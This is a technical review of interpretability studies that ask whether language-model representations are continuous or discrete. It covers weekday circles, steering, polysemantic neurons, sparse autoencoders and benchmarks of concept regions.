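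A larger problem is that the spline could have an advantage even if the arcs between days had no meaning. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring days is only 0.10 from the arc, but for days three apart the distance is 0.78. The spline presumably does better on longer paths because it passes through the days in between. A chain of seven straight segments joining neighbouring days would pass through them too. If that chain scored as well as the spline, the result would fit seven separate states as well as it fits a continuous ring.

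Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, bending a path through the model's activations until its outputs followed the output curve. This path was closer to the spline than the straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. The result shows that some activations make the model divide its probability between neighbouring days, but not that ordinary prompts produce those activations. Goodfire's plain-language account, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes seven clusters with a path fitted through them.

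### Steering at an early layer

Gupta and colleagues argue that steering at layer 28 would change the output smoothly even if the days were discrete. Layer 28 is so close to the output that moving the activation changes the logits fairly directly, and little computation remains that could turn an intermediate point into one day or the other.

They drew the same kind of curve at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the activations at the weekday's own token, and moved around it in equal increments. They used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and recorded the outcome at the end of the sentence. They avoided arithmetic questions because these push the model to name a day, which might make the outcome change in steps. Weekday names had 74 per cent of the next-token probability after the questions but only 2 per cent after the sentences.

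The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly on the arcs between days, giving seven steps around the circle. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother curve. Gupta and colleagues also followed the effect of the layer-2 steering through layers 3 to 31, and the contrast between days and arcs grew from layer to layer. The steps therefore form at least partly before the model converts its last activation into probabilities.

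On Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, steering at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering at layer 28 produced a smooth change. But the layer isn't the only difference between the two experiments, because steering at layer 2 moves the day named in the question, at that day's token, and steering at layer 28 moves the answer, at the last token. Gupta and colleagues could not have used the same token at both layers, because the last token contains no usable information about the answer at layer 2, and changing the weekday's token has no effect by layer 22.

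The circle in the question is also only indirectly connected to the circle in the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gets from one to the other by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the starting day around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from transferring part of the activation between prompts. Moving the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". In the other direction, moving the sum from a question about six months after August could make the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. The model combines the two numbers at layer 18, but a circle of answers does not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

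The arcs therefore have no evident use in answering these questions. Converting a day to a whole number might even produce the steps by itself, since a point between Monday and Tuesday has to become one number or the other. But this can't be the full explanation, because the steps also appear in the sentences about missed trains, which involve no arithmetic.

### Seven minima of sensitivity

Steps along one curve might be a peculiarity of that curve, so Gupta and colleagues also mapped sensitivity across the surrounding area. They used the points

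μ + r(σ(u) − μ),

where μ is the centre of the ring, σ(u) is the point on the spline at position u, and r is 0 at the centre and 1 on the ring. They took 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from the centre, up to r = 1.6. At each point, they measured how much a small change at layer 2 altered the activation at layer 28.

The map had seven minima, one at each day. Low sensitivity also extended outwards from each day beyond the ring, like spokes on a wheel. The table shows the ratio of sensitivity on the arcs between days to sensitivity at the days in three models. A value of 2 would mean the model is twice as sensitive between the days as at them.

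| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row measures the same thing as the steps, since the output changes fastest where the model is most sensitive to movement along the ring. The other rows add evidence. If sensitivity rose in only one direction, the Frobenius norm would hardly change, so Llama's rise of 12 per cent suggests that the model is more sensitive in many directions on the arcs. However, the effect is modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

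The weekday names might cause the pattern, because each has its own token and the model has to choose among them. Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a space before it) from the output and measured the changes again. The pattern became much weaker, but all seven peaks remained. It also appeared in random sets of 14 other tokens. The tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday names' vectors than those of random tokens. The names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully account for it.

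Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations. The spline might also stray from the natural activations between the averages and pass through a region of higher sensitivity, even if the concept is continuous. Gupta and colleagues accept that the high sensitivity could be specific to this way of drawing the curve, but reply that this would also be a reason to distrust fitted curves.

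Testing a concept with many known values could show whether the method itself creates the minima in sensitivity. For example, one could draw a curve through the activations for every tenth year of the twentieth century and measure sensitivity at the years in between. If the minima appeared only at the ten years used to draw the curve, the method would be creating them. Weekdays can't be tested this way, because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday.

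### Clock time

If the ring represents time continuously, late evening on Monday should lie almost halfway from the centre of Monday to the centre of Tuesday. The centres of neighbouring days are about 51° apart on average, so the midnight between them should be about 26° from each.

Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was … on Monday", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's name. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as in Engels and colleagues' test. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

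The model did represent the clock time, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays. The activations varied most along a direction that followed the hour almost exclusively and was at 88° to that plane. The plane contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation among the averages for different hours.

Even a small shift could matter if later layers used it, so Gupta and colleagues also tested its effect. They gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Then they moved the activation at "Wednesday" in three ways, always by the same distance:

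| Movement | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | under 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction | under 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | −1.8 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | +1.1 hours |

If positions along the ring stored the time of day, moving halfway to the next day would change the predicted time by twelve hours, but it changed by only about a minute. The test could detect an effect, since an equally large push in the direction that separates early from late times moved the prediction by more than an hour (third and fourth rows). This is strong evidence that Llama does not use the arcs to store the time of day, at least in these prompts.

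The steering test does not quite settle the original result. Engels and colleagues found the shifts in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, whereas the steering test covered layers 2 to 28 of Llama. It also used only questions about the hour. A small shift towards Tuesday might affect something else, such as how likely the model is to mention Tuesday next.

### Doubt between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also represent "Monday or Tuesday". In the steering experiments at layer 28, the model divided its probability between neighbouring days at such points, so this reading of the arcs was plausible.

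Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The wording had five levels, from "always" on one day and "never" on the other to the reverse. The two days were one, two or three days apart. They recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 28 of Llama.

As the wording became more balanced between the two days, the activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of them. When the wording favoured neither day, the activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when it indicated only one day. Their angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. Once the wording favoured the other day, between 76 and 95 per cent of the activations lay near that day's spoke and moved outwards again. Five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds, gave the same general pattern.

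The measurements are also evidence against a simple mixture of the two days. On a straight line between two days on a circle, the halfway point lies midway between them in angle and is closer to the centre than the days themselves, by 10 per cent if they are neighbours, 38 per cent if they are two apart, and 78 per cent if they are three apart. The activations did not turn towards the midway angle, and their distance from the centre did not vary this widely.

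Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar result. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to add larger numbers of days, which made its answers less certain, and averaged the activations separately for sums of different sizes. The averages formed a series of circles, like rings around a tube, with uncertainty increasing from one ring to the next. Steering around a ring still went through the days in order. In both studies, uncertainty moved the activation to a different part of the space without moving it from one day towards another.

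The test is weakest for neighbouring days, where it matters most, because their spokes are so close that the activations do not form cleanly separate groups. The activations do separate clearly for days two or three apart, but nobody would expect doubt between Monday and Thursday to lie on the arc between them, because Tuesday and Wednesday are already there.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

The arcs might represent something other than clock time or doubt. To search more widely, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each was 16 tokens long and ended in the name of a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and recorded where the rest fell on it at layer 28.

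The arcs between neighbouring days looked full at first. Activations for a single day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. This might mean that real text fills the space between the days, or that the preceding words move all seven days together.

To separate movement of the whole ring from rotation around it, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This removes any movement that all the days share but would leave a rotation intact. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven distinct clusters, so most of the apparent filling had come from the context moving the whole ring.

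A few activations could still lie on the arcs after the subtraction, since the halfway point between neighbouring days is only 0.45 from each. But the clusters did not spread along the ring, as they should have if the context regularly moved Monday's activations partway towards Tuesday's.

The choice of text limited what this search could find. Every excerpt ended in one of the seven names, so the sample could not include the activation for "weekend", which Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. The activations also could not reflect a word that came after the name, such as "night" in "Monday night". Sixteen tokens also leave little room for a story in which the time of day matters.

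### What each side can still maintain

Engels and colleagues' main claim still holds. The models arrange weekdays in a circle, and changing an activation's position on the circle changes their answers. Both could be true even if the positions between days represented nothing. The claim that the circle respects a continuous notion of time is now much weaker, because the shifts were small, no larger than those for rain, and didn't affect the predicted hour in Llama.

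Wurgaft and colleagues can still recommend the curve for steering, since Gupta and colleagues do not dispute that it gives an orderly sequence of answers at layer 28. The claim that the whole curve follows natural activations is harder to defend. Wurgaft and colleagues justify the curve as a path through the regions where activations are concentrated, but weekday activations seem to form seven clusters, with few activations along the arcs between them.

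Gupta and colleagues can say that the proposed uses of the arcs have failed the tests so far, but they can't rule out that some input occupies the arcs. They tested time, doubt and ordinary text in only one model. Engels and Michaud commented on a draft of the Gupta paper, as did Thomas Fel, one of Wurgaft's co-authors. As of early December 2026, neither of the earlier groups appears to have published a reply.

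The region for "weekday" still seems to be connected at layer 28, since Wurgaft and colleagues' curve leads from any day to any other while the model keeps naming weekdays. But the region does not seem to be convex, since the straight line does worse, and Goodfire reports that it can make the model predict words that are not days. Within the region, the change from Monday to Tuesday is better described as crossing a border than as passing through intermediate values.

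Running the same tests on a continuous concept would show how much weight to give this result. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour. If moving from red to yellow at an early layer also produced steps, even though pictures or descriptions of orange filled the space between the two colours, steps would not be a sign that a concept is discrete. If the change were gradual, the seven steps for weekdays would be much stronger evidence that the concept of weekdays is discrete.

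## Whether one neuron or dictionary unit is one feature

Researchers often name a single unit, such as a neuron or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, after whatever activates it. The name can be misleading if the unit responds to several unrelated things or covers only a small part of a feature that has many values. Checking intermediate cases helps detect both problems, but those cases have to be real inputs.

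### A neuron for cats and cars

AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The neuron might be detecting something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. To test this, researchers can generate many images that strongly activate the neuron and check whether any show other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. Tests of this kind on similar neurons found only cats and cars, which suggests that the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

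The test is whether there is a gap between the things that activate the neuron. If the neuron detected sleekness, a series of other sleek things that also activate it would connect cats to cars. Activation space has no such gap, because the region where a single neuron is active is a half-space and therefore connected. A blend of a cat photograph and a car photograph might well activate the neuron too. The in-between cases therefore have to be real objects rather than mixtures of the two.

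If snakes and ferrets do not activate the neuron, this rules out sleekness as the shared property, but the neuron might still respond to another one, such as two bright circles side by side, which could be eyes or headlights. Generating images without deciding in advance what to look for is the more useful part of the test, because it could produce an in-between case that nobody had thought of.

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. If features can overlap slightly, n neurons can represent about e^(Cn) of them, where C depends on how much overlap is allowed. Such neurons seem to be common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

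### Single-meaning regions along one direction

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) looked for something with a single meaning that is smaller than a neuron's whole region. Their examples include a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and a neuron in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

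A ReLU network divides activation space into flat-sided cells, and within each cell the rest of the network computes a single linear function. A binary string recording which later units are on identifies each cell. Crossing a wall between two cells typically turns one unit on or off, so the network computes similar functions in neighbouring cells. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of neighbouring cells, and that a direction with several meanings passes through or near several such groups.

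They looked for these groups by clustering activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as a particular kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the strings of ones and zeros also produced meaningful groups, including one for "http" and "https". In GPT-2, the units switch on gradually, so the boundaries between cells are blurred.

These clusters are weak evidence that a neuron's meanings are separate. Black and colleagues say that any small enough region should have a single meaning, because networks treat nearby activations alike. They also say that any algorithm that groups nearby activations should find such clusters. There may also be no gaps between the clusters. A stronger test would check whether any real images produce activations between the clusters for dog noses and metal poles.

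Black and colleagues also found directions that have a single meaning. They obtained 64 directions from the fourth layer of GPT2-small, using a method that rewrites activations as sums of recurring patterns. For each direction, the activations most closely aligned with it mostly shared one meaning. A neuron with several meanings therefore does not show that every direction has several.

### Counting the walls between classes

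If the boundaries between cells separate meanings, there should be more of them between a dog image and a coffee cup image than between two dog images. Black and colleagues tested this by counting the later units that were on for one image and off for the other, then dividing by the distance between the two activations. Images of different classes tend to have activations that are further apart, so without the division there would be more boundaries between them even if the boundaries didn't separate meanings.

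In a trained InceptionV1, the density of walls was slightly lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. This difference was far too consistent to be due to chance, and it grew in later layers. It did not appear in an untrained network. The measure probably misses some walls, because it does not count a unit that switches on along the way and then off again.

Interpolation gave less clear results. Black and colleagues rotated the activation for one image towards the activation for another and estimated the density of walls around each step. In one example, the density was highest where the predicted class changed most often, but the trend was weak. Averaged over 200 paths, the density rose near the middle of the path only in the earlier layers. They attribute this rise to the path leaving the region of typical activations, which can happen even if the path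 crosses no boundary between meanings.

They also lengthened and shortened activations without changing their direction. Lengthening the activation for a cougar eventually changed the label to "cheetah", and many such label changes happened where there were few walls. Shortening an activation brought it to a dense layer of walls, even when it pointed in a random direction. The number of walls therefore doesn't reliably indicate a change in meaning. Sensitivity may be a better indicator, since two cells with a wall between them can compute almost the same function.

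### Five descriptions for each unit

Most automated methods give each unit a single description, which hides any other meanings it has. In 2025, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, introduced a method that gives each unit five:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of the unit's activations.
2. Convert each excerpt into a vector that summarises its meaning, and divide the vectors into five clusters.
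3. Show a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster and ask it to describe what they have in common.

The average similarity between the five descriptions measures how consistent the unit's meaning is. One neuron in GPT-2 XL scored 0.38, and a person who read the same excerpts rated its consistency at 0.40. For a dictionary unit from a Gemma model, all five descriptions mentioned time. The scores generally agreed with people's ratings, but the comparison covered only eight units and seven people.

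Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write texts to match it. The table shows how often these texts activated the unit more strongly than random texts did, and chance would be 0.5.

| Units | Best earlier method | Average of the five descriptions | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
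| GPT-2 Small dictionary units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma dictionary units | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but there their method gets five attempts and the earlier methods get one. The average scores are no better than the score of a single description, except for GPT-2 XL, where the average is 0.01 higher. If a unit had five meanings, all five descriptions should score well. The low averages suggest that many of the descriptions do not match anything the unit responds to.

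The algorithm always returns five clusters, even for a unit with one meaning, so the number of clusters doesn't show how many meanings a unit has. The excerpts are up to 512 tokens long, so the clusters may reflect their topics instead of the words that activate the unit. The method also doesn't test in-between cases. One could do this by choosing texts whose vectors lie between two clusters and checking whether they activate the unit too.

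### Covering a curve with dictionary units

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c.

Here dᵢ is the direction of unit i and zᵢ is its strength, which is never negative. Training reduces the squared error of the sum while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Each unit has a fixed direction and can vary only in strength, so a feature whose values lie on a curve needs several units.

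An autoencoder can represent the same curve with different sets of units. Two units are enough for a circle if their strengths are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ and the autoencoder subtracts a constant vector. Both units are then active almost everywhere, and neither corresponds to a particular value of θ. The autoencoder can instead use many units that each cover a short stretch of the circle. These units are easier to name, but examining them one at a time would not reveal the circle.

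Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found short stretches of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters written since the last break. In a dictionary of 10 million units, they found ten that represented this count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten were active.

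They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variation among them. The ten units alone could reproduce this curve closely, apart from slight kinks near the units' directions.

The best evidence that this is one feature is how the model uses the curve. An attention head compares the character count with the line width by rotating one curve to line up with the other at a small offset. The cosine between matching directions on the two curves was at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterwards. The same rotation works for every line width, so the head does not need a separate rule for each of the ten units. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the model's line-break predictions by replacing the average for one count with the average for another in only those six dimensions.

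The model stores the count along a curve through six dimensions, which can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the activations much longer. A straight line would be simpler, but it would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable. A weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the counts lie on a straight line. We can also work out how far along the wire of a coiled spring a point is from its height, even though the wire is not straight.

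Character counts are whole numbers, so no count lies between 41 and 42. However, probes that estimated the count were typically wrong by about five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts probably overlap, leaving no gaps along the curve. Whether a feature looks continuous can depend on how precisely the model distinguishes its values.

### How autoencoders divide features in practice

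In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the compact solution "capture" and the division into short stretches "tiling". They trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many units they needed to reconstruct the curves for concepts such as years, colours and temperature. Reconstruction kept improving as they added units well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies, so the autoencoders had not found a compact solution. Many units also overlapped or duplicated one another instead of dividing the curves neatly, a mixture they call "dilution".

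To find out what causes this, they built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. When the autoencoder could use very few units at a time, it broke the shapes into pieces. It captured them most compactly with a limit of around four units, and higher limits spread the shapes across more units. Because the experimenter sets this limit, we can't infer how many features the network has from the number of units that cover a concept.

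The units that belong to one curve can be hard to recognise because, if each covers a different stretch, they may be active for different inputs and point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped units by whether they tended to be active together or one without the other, after controlling for all the other units. This separated the units for colours, weekdays and temperature more clearly than comparing their directions did, though the test used only three units for each concept.

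### Curves for a model's beliefs

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a feature that can take intermediate values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the researchers raised the mean from 300 to 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100, the activations moved along a smooth curve.

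Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise nine means, spaced 50 apart. The probes for neighbouring means were similar, and they could construct a probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without further training. The nine probes therefore seem to be samples from a continuous family. The researchers expect that probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not form such a family.

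Halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700, steering gave predictions with a mean of 500, but they were too spread out, possibly because the model was mixing the distributions at the two ends. An equal mixture would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

The curve had some advantages in this test. Sarfati and colleagues drew it through the averages for several means, including some between the endpoints, so it could pass close to the right answer for 500. They also steered at the last layer, where we would expect a smooth change even for separate values. The probes are better evidence of continuity because they come from ordinary activations and worked at every layer.

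In another experiment, the mean of the numbers switched abruptly from 300 to 700. The model's predicted mean caught up quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The activations moved through states of high uncertainty instead of along the curve of confident predictions. As with the weekdays, the model seems to represent uncertainty between two values in a different part of activation space from the values between them.

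### When a curve counts as one feature

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah sets two conditions for a feature with several dimensions. Features must combine by addition, so that the activation is the sum of their contributions, and the length of a feature's contribution must represent its strength. A change in the feature's value must therefore change the direction of its contribution.

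Under these conditions, each value of a continuous feature has its own direction. Treating every direction as a separate feature would give infinitely many features, with no natural way to choose among them. Olah suggests that it is more natural to speak of one feature if the values are continuous, for example if the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues later looked for this in Llama and found almost no sign of it.

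Sarfati and colleagues could not reproduce the activations for all combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding a contribution from one belief curve to a contribution from the other. By the first condition of Olah's standard, the mean and standard deviation would therefore be two coordinates of one feature rather than two features.

Modell and colleagues give a formal version of this idea. They write the activation as a sum over the features f that are present,

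x = Σ ρ_f v_f,

where ρ_f is the strength of the feature and v_f is a vector of length 1 that represents its value. If z is the value, then v_f = φ(z), where φ is continuous and gives every value a different vector. They also assume that the set of values is closed and bounded, which makes the inverse of φ continuous too. The vectors must then form the same number of connected pieces as the values do.

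If we already know that some activations represent the values of one feature, we can count the pieces they form to find how many separate parts the set of values has. But this count cannot show that the activations belong to one feature. The definition allows a feature's values to be any closed and bounded set with a distance between its members, so "cat" and "car" could be the two values of a single feature. Ruling this out requires other evidence, such as evidence that later layers use the two differently.

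Modell and colleagues add a second assumption, which concerns distance. For values a short distance d apart, they assume that the cosine between the vectors is g(d²) for some smooth, decreasing function g with g(0) = 1. Since the vectors have length 1,

|v − v′|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

A small step of size d between values therefore moves the vector by √(−2g′(0)) · d. Summing these steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the distance travelled through the values. This prediction depends on how distance between values is measured. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the dictionary units covered wider ranges at higher character counts, so the right measure there may be closer to a proportional difference than to a number of characters.

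### Testing whether a region matches a concept

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a representation is exclusive (containing only the concept) and complete (covering all of it). The concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. A region that holds several features would not be exclusive to one concept, and a unit that covers only part of a feature would be incomplete.

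They sample points from a proposed representation, such as a direction, a subspace or a fitted curve. They then move the model's activation towards each point,

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs,

where h is the original activation, s is the sampled point and α is the strength of the push. Another language model reads the text that the steered model writes. It gives a concept score from 0 to 2 for whether the concept appears. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the texts cover the concept, so a representation of animals that produces only dogs scores poorly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two and two others, for fluency and for following instructions.

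| Representation in Gemma-3-1B | Concept | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary units that best match the concept | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| One direction, from the difference between two averages | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| One Gaussian region | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Flat subspace through the concept's average | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

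The dictionary units did poorly on both counts, which fits the idea that each covers only part of a concept. But the sampling put them at a disadvantage. Appapogu and colleagues sampled around zero for the dictionary units and around the concept's average for the subspaces, and found that this choice accounted for much of the subspaces' advantage. They also describe drawing strengths from a bell curve centred on zero, which would make about half of them negative, although a dictionary unit's strength is never negative.

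The concept score is also an imperfect test of exclusivity, because it measures only whether the concept is present. A direction that made the model write about cats and cars in the same sentence could still get the maximum score for animals.

For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also tested a fitted curve. It scored 1.93 overall in Gemma-3-27B, the best result for that model, but 1.71 in Llama-3.1-8B, below all five flat subspaces. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so 1.93 requires a concept score above 1.7. Since the samples were spread evenly along the curve, most points between the days must have produced text about days. This adds to the evidence that "weekday" is a connected region in late layers, but a representation made up of seven separate points could also get the maximum score.

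### A connected region with two features

An example adapted from Black and colleagues shows how a network can use one connected region for two features. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears and car wheels, while neuron B responds to dog noses and car wheels. A unit in the next layer detects cars by computing

C = ReLU(A + B − 1.5).

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat ear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
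| Halfway point | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car wheel | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A stays at full strength along the straight line from the cat ear to the car wheel, so an interpolation test that recorded only A would find no boundary. But C stays at zero for the first half of the line and then rises. The network tells the two features apart by combining A with B, and a test has to include a later readout such as C to detect the difference.

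### A disconnected region with one feature

The curve for years provides the reverse case. Bhalla and colleagues found that most of their autoencoders had units that activated on every tenth year, apparently in response to the last digit. The years that activate such a unit lie in separate stretches of the curve, but they share a single property, such as ending in 7. The last digit counts as a feature only if later layers use it, which Bhalla and colleagues did not test.

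A coil shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation for the year 1900 + y is

(cos(36°y), sin(36°y), y/100).

The curve completes one turn every ten years. A unit that is active when the first number exceeds 0.9 responds to 1900, 1910, 1920 and so on, but not to the years on either side, for which the number is only 0.81. The ten stretches where the unit is active are separate along the curve, although they all lie on the same side of one flat boundary. The region is therefore disconnected if we consider only the activations that years produce, but connected if we consider the whole activation space.

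Separate stretches can also be a side effect of fitting a curve into few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that a probe for one character count also responded faintly to some much higher and lower counts, with weaker responses in between. They reproduced this "ringing" by projecting a circle of 150 points into five dimensions. In a simplified version, the cosine between two points separated by an angle θ is

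(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

This is 1 at θ = 0, falls to 0 at 72° and about −0.25 at 108°, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. With a threshold of 0.1, the region for a single value has two pieces, but at 0.3 the second piece disappears.
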